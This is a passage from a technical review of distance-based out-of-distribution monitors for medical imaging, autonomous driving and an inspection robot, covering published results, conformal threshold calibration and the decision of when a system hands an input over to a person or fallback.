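*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (Graf, Patel and colleagues, 2026) avoids averaging over the image by scoring every pixel. The system looks for liver damage in mice, as a drug developer does before testing a drug on people. The data were 742 microscope slides from 44 earlier animal studies. A veterinary pathologist outlined healthy tissue, nine kinds of lesion, and artefacts such as folds, blur and dark spots.

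The researchers trained a network on healthy tissue and eight of the lesions, starting from the general image network DINOv2. They held out the ninth lesion, apoptosis (the death of single cells), and the artefacts as unknown anomalies. The outliers were therefore natural, unaltered images, and the pathologist had decided what was abnormal. The test slides came from different studies from the training slides.

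The system processes each pixel as follows:

1. The network assigns the pixel to a class, such as healthy tissue or inflammation.
2. The system computes the normalised Mahalanobis distance from the pixel's features to the mean of that class.
3. It compares the distance with a threshold for that class, which accepts 99.6% of the training and validation pixels assigned to it.
4. If the distance exceeds the threshold, the system marks the pixel as an unknown anomaly.

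The most serious mistake is to label an anomaly as healthy. This system did so for only 0.11% of the pixels from unknown anomalies, compared with 21% to 41% for six other methods, including the highest softmax probability and the energy score. It also raised few false alarms, flagging 0.35% of healthy pixels as some kind of anomaly, compared with 0.28% for the energy score.

The separate thresholds are not the main reason for this success, because the system still classified only 0.30% of the unknown pixels as healthy when it used a single threshold for all classes. But it also classified 28% of the pixels from known lesions as unknown, because some kinds of lesion vary more than healthy tissue does. Separate thresholds reduced this to 3.6%, but raised the share of unknown pixels classified as a known lesion from 0.7% to 10.5%. Graf and colleagues still prefer separate thresholds because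 they expect known lesions to occur more often in practice than unknown ones.

The design also deals with the objection to premise 1 that a monitor fitted to an archive that includes diseased cases will treat common diseases as familiar. Here, familiar lesions are still labelled as lesions, so distance is needed only to detect abnormalities that the labels don't cover. The network had also learned to distinguish eight kinds of damage, so its features probably record details of cell structure that a network with a narrower task could ignore.

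The figure of 0.11% refers to pixels, not lesions. The test set contained 78 outlined areas of unknown anomalies, averaging 2,741 square micrometres, several times the size of a liver cell. Large artefacts therefore probably account for most of the pixels, and the system could miss a number of dying (apoptotic) cells with little effect on the figure. There is some direct evidence that it can find them. Apoptotic pixels were on average more than four times as far from their predicted class as pixels from the known classes. The system also flagged several areas that the pathologist had not marked, and an expert confirmed that they contained apoptotic cells.

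Many of the false alarms came from healthy liver cells that had stored little glycogen, a form of sugar. These cells look denser and pinker than most of the healthy cells in the training set. In a separate drug study, the system marked parts of a healthy liver from the low-dose group as unknown for this reason. The tissue does differ from most of the training data, so Graf and colleagues say that this is "not an error", but a toxicologist who wants to know whether the drug harmed the liver would count it as a false alarm.

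The system averages its features and predictions over 36 shifted views to smooth out errors at the edges of image tiles. This increases the processing time from about 3 minutes to 83 minutes per slide.

### Failed outlines of the liver

Radiotherapy planners need to know exactly where the liver is. Networks can outline it on a scan, usually so well that a clinician may stop checking the outlines carefully. Woodland and colleagues tested whether distance scores could identify poor outlines. They defined an outlier as an image whose outline had a Dice score below 95%, because outlines above that level rarely need editing. One network produced only one outline that good, so they lowered its threshold to 80%, which they consider acceptable for clinical use.

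All the scans were real and unaltered. The table shows the AUROC for detecting failures, with the best settings for each method.

| Test scans and network | Failures | Mahalanobis | k-nearest-neighbour | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 MRI scans, first hospital, Swin UNETR | 14 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 352 MRI scans, second hospital, Swin UNETR | 7 (below 80%) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| The same 352 scans, nnU-Net | 349 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
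| 248 CT scans, nnU-Net | 22 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The strong MRI results support premise 4, but less firmly than they seem to. Woodland and colleagues chose the settings on the test scans themselves, so a hospital should expect lower figures. With 27 scans, the differences between the methods in the first row could easily be due to chance. The result in the third row depends on only three scans that did not count as failures. The second row is the best evidence that distance can work when confidence does not, though it includes only seven failures. Catching 90% of them with the Mahalanobis distance meant also flagging about a third of the good outlines.

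On CT, both distances were weak and the softmax probability did slightly better. The CT network had trained on 2,840 varied scans, including some with stents and surgical needles. Its average Dice score was 97%, with a standard deviation of only 1 point, so most of its failures were probably just under the limit. Such small differences in quality may have little to do with how unusual the scan is.

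The results also depend heavily on how the engineer prepares the features. Without dimensionality reduction, the covariance matrix for the first network took about 2.6 hours to invert, and the inverse filled 75.5 gigabytes. The average distance was about 1,200 for the training scans, 1.47 billion for test scans with good outlines and 1.52 billion for those with bad ones. The network had far more features than its 337 training scans, so the training data didn't vary at all in most directions, and any difference in those directions produced an enormous distance. Every scan from the new hospital was therefore extremely far from the training data, and the AUROC was 0.48. Keeping only the 256 directions with the most variance raised it to 0.93. Woodland and colleagues warn that this may discard information that matters for small structures such as tumours.

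Nearest-neighbour distance worked better without reduction, with an AUROC of 0.87 for the same network. But it requires a hospital to store features from every training patient, which raises privacy concerns. The usual alternative is to store a summary, such as a mean and a covariance matrix, but Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025) object in *DIsoN* that this loses detail. They propose training a small network to distinguish each new scan from the training images and counting the rounds this takes. An unusual scan should take fewer rounds because it is easier to separate. The hospital and the developer exchange only the network's weights, so neither has to share images, but the training must be repeated for every new scan.

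Six of the 27 scans at the first hospital came from one patient with a large tumour and missing segments of the liver. Both distance scores placed these scans much farther from the training data than any others, yet the quality of their outlines varied widely. The monitor had detected the unusual anatomy but did not identify which outlines needed correcting.

### Measuring the outline instead of the scan

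Joham and colleagues tested networks that outline the prostate or the hippocampus, a part of the brain, on scans from real hospitals with different equipment or patients. They compared distances based on the whole image with distances based on the outline. They measured the error in each result as one minus its Dice score against the correct outline supplied with the data set, and did not set a limit for failure.

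To evaluate a score, they ranked the scans from least to most suspicious and computed the average error of the first *k*. They averaged this over all values of *k* and subtracted the result for a perfect ranking, so lower is better. The figures below are for the prostate, in percentage points. "Within hospitals" means they ranked each hospital's scans separately and averaged the results.

| What the Mahalanobis distance measures | All hospitals together | Within hospitals |
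|---|---|---|
| Features of the whole image | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Features from the outlined area | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| The same, with the outline drawn on the image | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Shape of the outline | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The features came from DINOv3, a general image network. Joham and colleagues found that its whole-image features reflect how a hospital's scans look, not whether the outline is correct. Restricting the features to the outlined area nearly halved the excess error within hospitals. The shape score uses the outline but not the image. It compares properties such as roundness and greatest diameter with those of correct outlines in the training data.

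The difference between the two columns matters for any test that pools hospitals. Suppose a network works well on all ten scans from one hospital and badly on all ten from another, and a monitor can recognise the hospital but ranks scans within each one at random. It will correctly order all 100 pairs of scans from different hospitals and about half of the 90 pairs from the same hospital. That gives 145 of 190 pairs, or 76%, without any information about individual patients beyond which hospital scanned them. The ranking could help a manager decide which hospital's scans need review, but it would not help a radiologist at either hospital decide which of that hospital's scans to check.

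Within hospitals, the shape score did not differ significantly from the best version of the image features. Neither differed clearly from an established method (2.2 points) that aligns each scan with the training scans and checks whether the outline still fits. But the five hospitals contributed only 86 prostate scans in total, so the study could have missed moderate differences.

Like SMIRK's rule against pedestrians in midair, the shape score checks the output against what is known about the object. This works because prostates have a fairly consistent shape. Lesions vary more in shape, and Joham and colleagues expect that detecting failures in outlining them would depend more on the image's appearance.

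## Driving: weather, debris and familiar objects in unfamiliar places

Unlike a chest X-ray, which shows one patient, a photograph taken from a car can show dozens of objects, most of which the driver can safely ignore. An alarm for the whole scene doesn't show which part is unusual or whether that part matters.

Road scenes can be unusual in roughly three ways. The whole image can change, as it does in fog, in darkness or in a foreign country. A small object can appear on the road, such as a brick, which changes only a few pixels but may cause a crash. Familiar objects can also appear in an unfamiliar arrangement, as when a lorry carries traffic lights or a billboard shows a stop sign. A car that mistakes these for signals it must obey may brake on an open road.

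### Where to measure the distance

A network that processes road scenes typically computes a feature vector for every position on a grid. An engineer can average these vectors and compute one distance for the whole image, compute a distance at each position (usually called a per-pixel distance), or compute one for each object the network has detected. The table shows what each type of distance can reveal.

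| Case | Whole image | Per pixel | Per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, darkness, new country | Yes, if the features record the change | Yes, often across much of the image | Only if the objects themselves look different |
| Small debris | Hardly | Yes, if the debris fills enough of a position | Only if the network detects the debris as an object |
| Familiar object in an odd place | Only if the features record the arrangement | Only if the features include the surroundings | Usually not, because the object looks ordinary |

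In *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that obstacles cover only 0.12% of the pixels in LostAndFound, a collection of German street scenes. On a grid of 128 by 64 positions, this is about 10 of 8,192, so averaging distances across the grid would hide debris even more than it hides a small lung nodule. A per-pixel distance avoids this problem but creates many more chances for false alarms. A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary positions would flag about 82 in every image.

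An odd arrangement of familiar objects is difficult to detect because a network's features may not record how the objects are arranged. If the features at each position depended only on what is visible there, moving a traffic light from its pole to a lorry would rearrange the feature vectors without changing them, so their average and the set of per-pixel distances would stay the same. Real networks combine information from neighbouring positions, so their features may reflect the surroundings. But a network can recognise traffic lights without encoding what they are attached to.

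### Rejecting pixels in new cities

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) tested a per-pixel Mahalanobis distance on changes of the first kind. They used three networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street scenes, to assign each pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, person or car. For each class, they computed the mean and covariance of the network's 19 outputs over up to a million correctly classified training pixels. They measured how far each new pixel's outputs were from the mean of its predicted class. Because this distance uses the outputs instead of hidden features, it cannot use information that the network discarded earlier.

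The researchers measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU). For each class, this is the number of pixels that the prediction and the correct labels share, divided by the number that either assigns to the class. If a network labels 100 pixels "person", 100 pixels show a person, and 80 pixels are in both groups, the IoU is 80/120, or 67%. The error is one minus the average IoU over the classes. Their hypothetical safety requirement was an error of at most 15% with at least half of the pixels kept.

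The table gives each network's error before any pixels were rejected by distance, then the share of pixels left once the threshold was strict enough to bring the error to 15%. PSPNet and DeepLab are network designs, and the DeepLab networks differ in the smaller network that supplies their features.

| Test images | PSPNet: error | Kept | DeepLab, MobileNet: error | Kept | DeepLab, ResNet: error | Kept |
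|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new images | 17.5% | 99.2% | 20.0% | 98.2% | 19.1% | 98.7% |
| Karlsruhe, larger set | 25.6% | 94.6% | 28.3% | 62.2% | 23.9% | 98.3% |
| Karlsruhe, smaller set | 27.2% | 86.2% | 29.1% | 46.4% | 25.3% | 93.5% |
| South-eastern Germany (Audi) | 40.6% | 0.3% | 47.2% | 0.01% | 31.2% | 42.7% |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.1% | 52.4% | 0.1% | 42.6% | 0.6% |
| Israel | 54.9% | 0.2% | 58.0% | 0.01% | 42.7% | 0.1% |

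In five of the six tests on images from Karlsruhe, the networks met the 15% error limit, often by rejecting only a few pixels. Rejecting a few pixels can lower the error noticeably because the average gives a rare class, such as traffic lights, as much weight as the road. On American and Israeli images, the networks had to discard more than 99% of the pixels to reach 15%. Even the best network would have had an error of 28.6% if it had kept half of them.

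The distance was also worst at finding errors in the images where the networks made the most errors. Its AUROC was 0.88 or 0.89 on the new Cityscapes images but between 0.54 and 0.73 on the American and Israeli ones. With PSPNet, a stricter threshold sometimes increased the error, because it removed correct pixels in preference to wrong ones. These results are also optimistic, because the researchers chose the range of thresholds separately for each image, which they say is infeasible in a moving car.

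Distance from the training cities does not explain the pattern. The Audi images also come from Germany, yet the networks did much worse on them than on the Karlsruhe images. Audi divides some of the Cityscapes classes more finely, so part of the measured error may reflect differences in labelling. The American and Israeli collection uses the same classes as Cityscapes, but some of its cameras point in other directions.

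Henriksson and colleagues call a set of images in-distribution if some threshold meets their requirement. This definition depends on the network's errors, so the results are not independent evidence that unfamiliar images cause errors. The score also improves when the monitor rejects the pixels of a misclassified pedestrian, because rejected pixels no longer count. The pedestrian is still in the road, and the researchers note that the car should proceed with caution when the monitor rejects pixels.

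### Changing one condition at a time

A large change in the image does not always make driving harder. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained networks to control a simulated car from camera images, then changed the scene, season, weather, time of day or other road users, alone and in combination. They measured how much each change harmed driving but did not run a monitor, so their results do not show whether a distance score would have flagged the changes.

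On average, moving from the countryside to a town reduced performance by 31%, and so did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10%, and moderate rain by 7%. For a network trained only at night, moving to daylight reduced it by 67%.

The harm did not grow steadily with the number of changes. The table shows results for a network that used features from BLIP-2, a general model trained on images and text. The network itself was trained only on rural roads with cars on dry summer days.

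| Change from the training conditions | Successful driving |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Night | 92.1% |
| Town | 60.6% |
| Town and rain | 80.7% |
| Town and night | 84.8% |
| Town, night and animals | 86.0% |

The network drove much better in the town at night than by day, although a distance that grew with every change in conditions would rank the town at night as farther from the training data. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make important edges easier to see.

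The harm also depended on the network. After one change, the average success rate was 89% for a network using BLIP-2's features but 63% for a similar network without pretrained features. A distance computed from a network's own features could in principle reflect such differences. Testing this would require running the monitor alongside the driving network and comparing the monitor's alarms with the network's failures.

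### Unknown objects and small debris

Distance does much better at finding unknown objects, provided the features are suitable. Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, applied the nearest-neighbour distance to each small patch of a road scene:

1. Run the training images through a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a class, and store about 100,000 of its patch features. Select them separately for each class so that rare classes remain represented.
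2. For each patch in a new image, find the three nearest stored vectors and average their distances.
3. Enlarge the resulting grid of scores to the size of the image.

They tested this on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 internet photographs of animals, unusual vehicles and other objects absent from the Cityscapes classes. The table gives the average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, and the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous ones. Random guessing would give an average precision of about 10%, because that is the share of pixels that are anomalous.

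| Network supplying the features | Precision, energy | Precision, distance | Precision, both | False alarms, energy | False alarms, distance | False alarms, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.6% | 27.8% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 54.7% | 42.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 40.0% | 40.9% | 46.7% | 59.4% | 40.0% | 41.7% |
| MiT-B2 | 69.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% | 27.7% | 18.4% | 16.0% |
| ViT-S | 56.4% | 79.5% | 79.8% | 34.5% | 19.8% | 18.2% |

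With ViT-S, a vision transformer, distance alone was far better than the energy score, and adding the energy score improved it only slightly. With the ResNet-50, distance had slightly lower precision than the energy score but raised fewer false alarms. On a second benchmark, made from simulated streets, the ResNet-50's distance was clearly worse on both measures.

Galesso and colleagues traced part of the transformers' advantage to the way they divide features into groups, called heads, and process each group separately. When they divided ConvNeXt's features into three groups as well, the distance worked better. Features from inside the transformers' attention mechanism also worked much better than those from the end of a block. They also found that detection tends to peak before training ends and then decline, much as Ren and colleagues found with genetic sequences.

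Their results for debris are weaker. On the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound, which contains small obstacles such as lost cargo, the combined score had the highest average precision (62.2%) among methods trained without example outliers. But to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, it had to flag 8.9% of the normal ones, compared with 5.2% for another method. In a 2,048 by 1,024 pixel image, 8.9% is more than 180,000 pixels. An obstacle that covers 0.23% of the image, the average in the benchmark's validation set, has fewer than 5,000 pixels.

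Galesso and colleagues attribute the weakness to the coarse grid of patches. If a patch covers 16 by 16 pixels, a brick that measures 8 by 8 fills only a quarter of it, and the road around the brick contributes to the same feature vector. A finer grid would help but would require more searches per image.

Even perfect detection of unknown objects would not tell the car which ones to avoid. An empty cardboard box and a box of tools may look equally unfamiliar, but only the box of tools is likely to damage the car. Xia and colleagues accounted for this when labelling their benchmark, ComsAmy. They count an object as an anomaly only if it is outside the Cityscapes classes, is in the driving area or could move into it, and is large or heavy enough for a collision to affect the car. This excludes roadside billboards and small twigs.

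### Bad weather and Indian roads

ComsAmy combines a change to the whole image with an unknown object. It has 468 photographs from the internet, 250 taken in clear weather and 218 in rain, snow, fog, darkness or other difficult conditions. Most of the detectors that Xia and colleagues tested did worse on the second group.

When set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels, a detector based on the highest softmax probability also flagged 68% of normal pixels in clear weather and 83% in difficult conditions. The shares were 44% and 61% for RPL, a newer detector that learns from example objects pasted into street scenes. They fell to 33% and 47% after Xia and colleagues retrained RPL with more realistic example objects and a new scoring rule.

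None of these detectors scores an image by its feature distance from the training data, so their failures are not evidence against distance. A per-pixel distance could have the same problem, because snow on a windscreen may move ordinary patches of road away from the stored features. This depends on the features, and ComsAmy does not test it. The clear and difficult photographs also show different scenes and objects, so weather may not be the only reason for the gap.

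RPL and a second recent detector worked better in night, frost and fog than in rain, blizzards and sandstorms. But in Mallak and Maalouf's simulator, darkness harmed driving much more than rain did. The networks, images and severity of the rain all differed, but the comparison suggests that the same change in weather can be more dangerous for one system than for another, even if both use the same kind of camera. For example, it may hide an animal from one network while another can still follow the road.

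Using a detector in a new country can also cause false alarms. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) tested 13 obstacle detectors, trained on German street scenes, on videos from India. They observed in example images that all the methods flagged many harmless regions, especially at night. Traffic and street layout differ greatly between the two countries, so ordinary Indian streets may be far from the detectors' training data.

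The measurements support this only in part. All 13 methods flagged regions less precisely on the Indian roads than on the German roads of LostAndFound. When the highest softmax probability was used as the score, precision fell from 35% in Germany to 12% in India. But with the threshold set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, the same score flagged a smaller share of normal pixels in India (27%) than in Germany (56%). The obstacles also differ between the two collections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the country.

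The 13 methods use class scores, masks that the network proposes for whole objects, or information from several video frames. None uses the distance from stored training features. Rai and colleagues removed the smallest obstacles from their tests, those under 100 pixels in the Indian videos and under 225 in LostAndFound, so the results leave out some of the debris that is hardest to see.

### People whom the detector misses

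A monitor for unknown objects isn't designed to flag pedestrians, which are familiar, but it is dangerous if the object detector misses one. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compared how well monitors predict such misses. It used everyday photographs instead of road scenes and counted an image as unsafe if YOLOv8, a widely used detector, missed at least one person in it.

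One monitor averaged YOLOv8's features over each image and measured their nearest-neighbour distance to the features of training images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. On ordinary photographs, this distance had an AUROC of 0.543 for identifying unsafe images, barely better than guessing. Averaging the features over the image may partly explain the poor result.

The distance was more useful when the style of the images changed. Its average AUROC was 0.689 across six new kinds of image, including sketches, paintings and scenes in bad weather. In these tests, unfamiliarity was related to failure, as premise 4 requires, but too weakly to give a dependable warning.

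The researchers' own monitor, KGFP, reached 0.929 on ordinary photographs and an average of 0.803 on the new kinds. It combines YOLOv8's features with those of DINO, a general image network, and learns from images labelled safe or unsafe. Its score is an angle between two feature vectors for the *same* image, not a distance from the training data.

The table shows how many people YOLOv8 detected out of all those in the accepted images. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it rejected 5% of the safe ordinary photographs.

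| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Average of six new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

KGFP's large advantage on ordinary photographs shrank on the new kinds of image, and the distance did better than KGFP on sketches and handmade objects. The paper's conclusion also gives 85% for new domains, but the results in the table contradict this.

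Unlike the distance measure, KGFP was trained on labelled misses. But the labels alone do not explain its advantage, because a simpler classifier trained on the same labels with DINO's features reached only 69.1% on ordinary photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that running a second large network takes time, which is a serious drawback in a moving car.

### Familiar objects in the wrong arrangement

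Most road anomaly benchmarks do not test unusual arrangements of familiar objects. In ComsAmy, traffic lights being carried on a lorry cannot count as an anomaly, because "traffic light" is one of the Cityscapes classes. A detector could get a perfect score and still mistake them for working signals.

Methods designed for these benchmarks may even suppress such cases. The method in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) looks for gaps in the area a network has identified as road. It then uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare each gap with descriptions of the 19 familiar classes, and treats the gap as normal if it matches one of them strongly enough. This avoids alarms for every car and pedestrian on the road, but it could also dismiss a traffic light that has fallen onto the road.

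The first step of the method uses knowledge about position instead of distance from the training data, as SMIRK's rules do. A gap in the road surface is worth checking wherever it appears. A rule for traffic lights could check whether the light is moving with a vehicle. Such rules work only for arrangements the engineer has thought of.

Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) proposed a more general approach in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*. Their system lists the objects in a scene and asks a language model whether anything about them could mislead the car. The model can draw on general knowledge about lorries and traffic lights, but this helps only if the description includes the fact that the lorry is carrying the lights. A list containing "lorry" and "traffic light" could also describe an ordinary junction.

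Two collisions in Phoenix in December 2023 show how an unusual arrangement of vehicles can affect a driverless car in real traffic. A tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across two lanes. Two driverless Waymo cars hit the pickup, a few minutes apart. When Waymo recalled the software in February 2024, it said its cars had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions.

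Pickups and tow trucks are both familiar, so each vehicle's distance from the training data might have been small when measured separately, although a distance that included their relative angle and movement might have been large. Waymo's explanation does not mention a distance monitor, so the collisions don't show how well one would have worked. A more direct check would have been to compare the pickup's predicted path with its actual path, which doesn't require a comparison with the training data.

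## From a score to a decision

An engineer who acts on a distance has to choose a threshold and decide what happens to inputs whose distance exceeds it. Premise 5 is that rejecting these inputs lowers the risk of harm. This can be false even if the monitor finds many of the network's errors, because most alarms may be unnecessary, or the person or machine that takes over may do worse than the network.

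### Conformal calibration

Engineers usually set the threshold using only familiar inputs that they kept out of training. Suppose a hospital measures the distances of 99 scans of this kind and uses the fifth-largest distance as the threshold. A new scan from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

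This procedure is known as conformal calibration. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express it as a p-value. For distances, the formula is

p = (1 + number of calibration inputs at least as far away) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration inputs. The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most 0.05.

The guarantee holds for any network and any distance formula, but it limits only false alarms. If a monitor gave every scan a random number instead of a distance, calibration would still keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, but the monitor would catch only 5% of the abnormal scans.

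Even the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have collected. With 99 scans, about one hospital in ten would have a false-alarm rate above 8%. With 999 scans and the threshold at the 50th-largest distance, the standard deviation of the rate falls from 2.2 to 0.7 percentage points. Bates and colleagues also derive stricter p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of users, but a detector that uses them can catch fewer outliers.

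The p-values are also hard to combine. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that they all depend on the same calibration set, so an unlucky set makes them all too small together. Fisher's method, a standard test for whether a batch contains any outliers, assumes that the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues show that with large samples and three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, the method's false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of 5%.

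The guarantee also requires new familiar inputs to resemble the calibration data. If a hospital replaces its scanner, every ordinary scan could exceed the old threshold. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested a similar change on a car detector that uses lidar, a laser scanner. Their score was based on the confidence of four networks rather than on distance. They chose a threshold in clear weather and used the same one in rain. The average share of wrong detections among those accepted in each frame rose from 9% to 17%, although the AUROC for telling wrong detections from correct ones also rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. The score ranked detections as well as before, but more detections were wrong, and the wrong ones were spread differently over the frames.

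### Limiting misses

Calibration can limit misses instead of false alarms if the engineer has examples of unsafe situations. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach for driver warnings and robotic grasping. If the engineer has 19 unsafe examples and sets the threshold just low enough to catch them all, the next unsafe situation has at most a 1 in 20 chance of going undetected.

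The quality of the score affects only the number of false alarms. If one of 19 abnormal scans is as close to the training data as a typical healthy scan, a distance threshold low enough to catch it will also flag about half of the healthy scans. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that a warning system fitted to 25 unsafe quadcopter flights kept its guarantee and raised fewer false alarms when it also used safe flights.

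The guarantee covers only unsafe situations like the examples. Nineteen scans with fractures can't limit the misses for a disease that nobody has labelled.

Luo and colleagues also warn that misses can occur together. This hardly matters to a driver who will face at most one imminent collision, but a company with thousands of cars could have many missed warnings at once. In their tests on two real driving datasets, the misses were not strongly correlated.

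### An inspection robot

Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, set thresholds from both successes and failures. Their robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot, uses a camera to read gauges in offices and industrial plants. The system works as follows:

1. Train one network on 14 videos of successful readings and another on 14 videos of known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. Each network learns to predict the next frame.
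2. Set a threshold for each network, using 45 other successes and 37 other failures.
3. Classify a new video as out-of-distribution if it exceeds both thresholds, as a known failure if it exceeds only the success threshold, and as a success if it exceeds only the failure threshold.

Ho and colleagues compared seven scores on test videos that included 53 out-of-distribution cases with glare, shadows or blur. The Mahalanobis distance detected all 53 at every threshold, but they describe it as "prone to overfitting to the calibration set". The inverse covariance matrix can be unstable, so the score may flag a valid reading as out-of-distribution merely because it looks different. Shrinkage and dimensionality reduction made the distance more stable but also removed much of the difference between ordinary and out-of-distribution videos.

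Overfitting undermines calibration, as a smaller example shows. Suppose an engineer fits a Gaussian with 20 features to 45 ordinary videos and then uses the same videos to set the threshold. Those 45 videos will have an average squared distance of about 20, but new ordinary videos will average about 39, because the covariance matrix fits the chance variation in the first 45. If 95% of the original videos fall below the threshold, most new ordinary videos will exceed it. Conformal calibration avoids this by using separate data for fitting and for setting the threshold.

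The study's figures for familiar videos need caution too. With thresholds at the 90th, 95th and 100th percentiles, the reported accuracy of the Mahalanobis distance was exactly 90%, 95% and 100% on both successes and known failures. But the test set had 45 successes and 37 failures, and neither 90% nor 95% of either group is a whole number of videos. The figures match the share of calibration videos that pass each threshold by design, so they may not measure performance on new videos.

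Ho and colleagues prefer another score, the error in predicting the features of the next frame. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, it correctly classified about 91% of the out-of-distribution cases, 92% of the known failures and 91% of the successes. They do not claim a conformal guarantee, because future videos may differ from the calibration data.

Ho and colleagues define out-of-distribution videos as not safety-critical, because the robot reports no reading for them. The dangerous cases are known failures, in which the robot may report a wrong reading and miss a fault in the equipment. Detecting every out-of-distribution video therefore did not identify the dangerous cases, which the system needed labelled examples of failure to recognise. The distinction also determines what the robot does next. If an image is out-of-distribution because it is blurred, the robot zooms in and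 tries again, but after a known failure it records the gauge and returns to it later.

### How many alarms are true

Suppose 100 of 100,000 scans are abnormal, and a monitor flags 90% of the abnormal scans and 5% of the normal ones. It then flags 90 abnormal scans and 4,995 normal ones, so only about 1.8% of its 5,085 alarms are correct.

The alarm still raises the chance that a scan is abnormal from 0.1% to 1.8%. But the assumed 90% detection rate is probably too high for a distance score, because the Mahalanobis distance detected fractures on chest X-rays poorly.

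For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% while the monitor still caught 90% of the abnormal scans. To set a rate that low, the hospital would need at least 1,109 calibration scans, because the smallest p-value that n scans can produce is 1/(n + 1).

Bates and colleagues prove that a standard statistical procedure can limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The procedure sets a stricter threshold when few inputs look unusual. According to *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026), existing methods mostly control this share on average, so it can be higher in any one batch.

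### Alarms from successive frames

A car camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 an hour. A false-alarm rate of 5% would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour.

Successive frames show the same road in the same light from almost the same position, so false alarms are likely to come in runs. All 1,800 could come from three minutes in an unfamiliar tunnel, and a rule requiring three alarms in a row would then remove hardly any of them. If the frames were independent, the same rule would reduce the chance of a false alarm at any given frame to 0.05³, or 0.0125%, leaving between four and five false alarms an hour.

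Misses also occur in runs. If frames were independent, a monitor that misses 10% of obstacles in a single frame would miss the same obstacle in five successive frames only once in 100,000 times. But a brick that looks like road in one frame will probably look like road in the next. Waiting for more frames also takes time. At 30 mph, a car that waits one second for ten alarms in a row travels another 13 metres.

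For the same reason, frames from one drive are not independent calibration examples. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, point out that existing conformal methods do not provide a guarantee for a whole journey, so they modify one to do so. Ho and colleagues instead use the highest score in each video, so each video counts as one example.

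### When to hand over

Whether an alarm rate is acceptable depends on the costs. Let q be the probability that the network's answer is wrong, given the monitor's score. Using the answer has an expected cost of q times the cost of an error. Handing over has its own cost, whether or not the network would have been right. The system should therefore hand over when

q × (cost of an error) > (cost of handing over)

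If a wrong diagnosis costs 50 times as much as a radiologist's review, the system should hand the scan to the radiologist whenever q, the probability that the system's diagnosis is wrong, exceeds 2%. The cost of handing over must include the radiologist's mistakes. If the radiologist gets 1% of the reviewed scans wrong, this adds 0.5 to a review cost of 1, and the limit rises to 3%. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970.

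A distance cannot be used as the probability that the network is wrong. Squaring every distance would change the scores but not the ranking, the AUROC or how often the network is wrong. To turn distances into probabilities, an engineer has to count the network's errors on labelled examples at each distance.

Whether to hand over flagged inputs can depend on the network. On the flagged steep-angle radar images in Rainey and colleagues' experiment, one network was wrong 75% of the time and another about 20%. If an error is twice as bad as handing over, the system should hand over when the error rate is above 50%, so it should hand over the first network's flagged images and keep the second network's answers.

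The probability also depends on how common outliers are. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule that includes this. The system should hand over when

r(x) + (c₂ − c₃) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > c₁

Here r(x) is the expected loss from answering if the input is familiar, and π is the share of outliers among all inputs. The ratio g(x) measures how much more probable the input is among outliers than among familiar inputs. The losses are c₁ for handing over a familiar input, c₂ for answering an outlier and c₃ for handing over an outlier.

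Suppose a scan has r = 0.02 and g = 20, and we assign a loss of 1 to an error and 0.05 to any handover. If 0.1% of scans are outliers, the left side is about 0.04, so the system should use the network's answer. If 1% are outliers, the left side is about 0.21, so the system should hand over the same scan, even though its distance has not changed.

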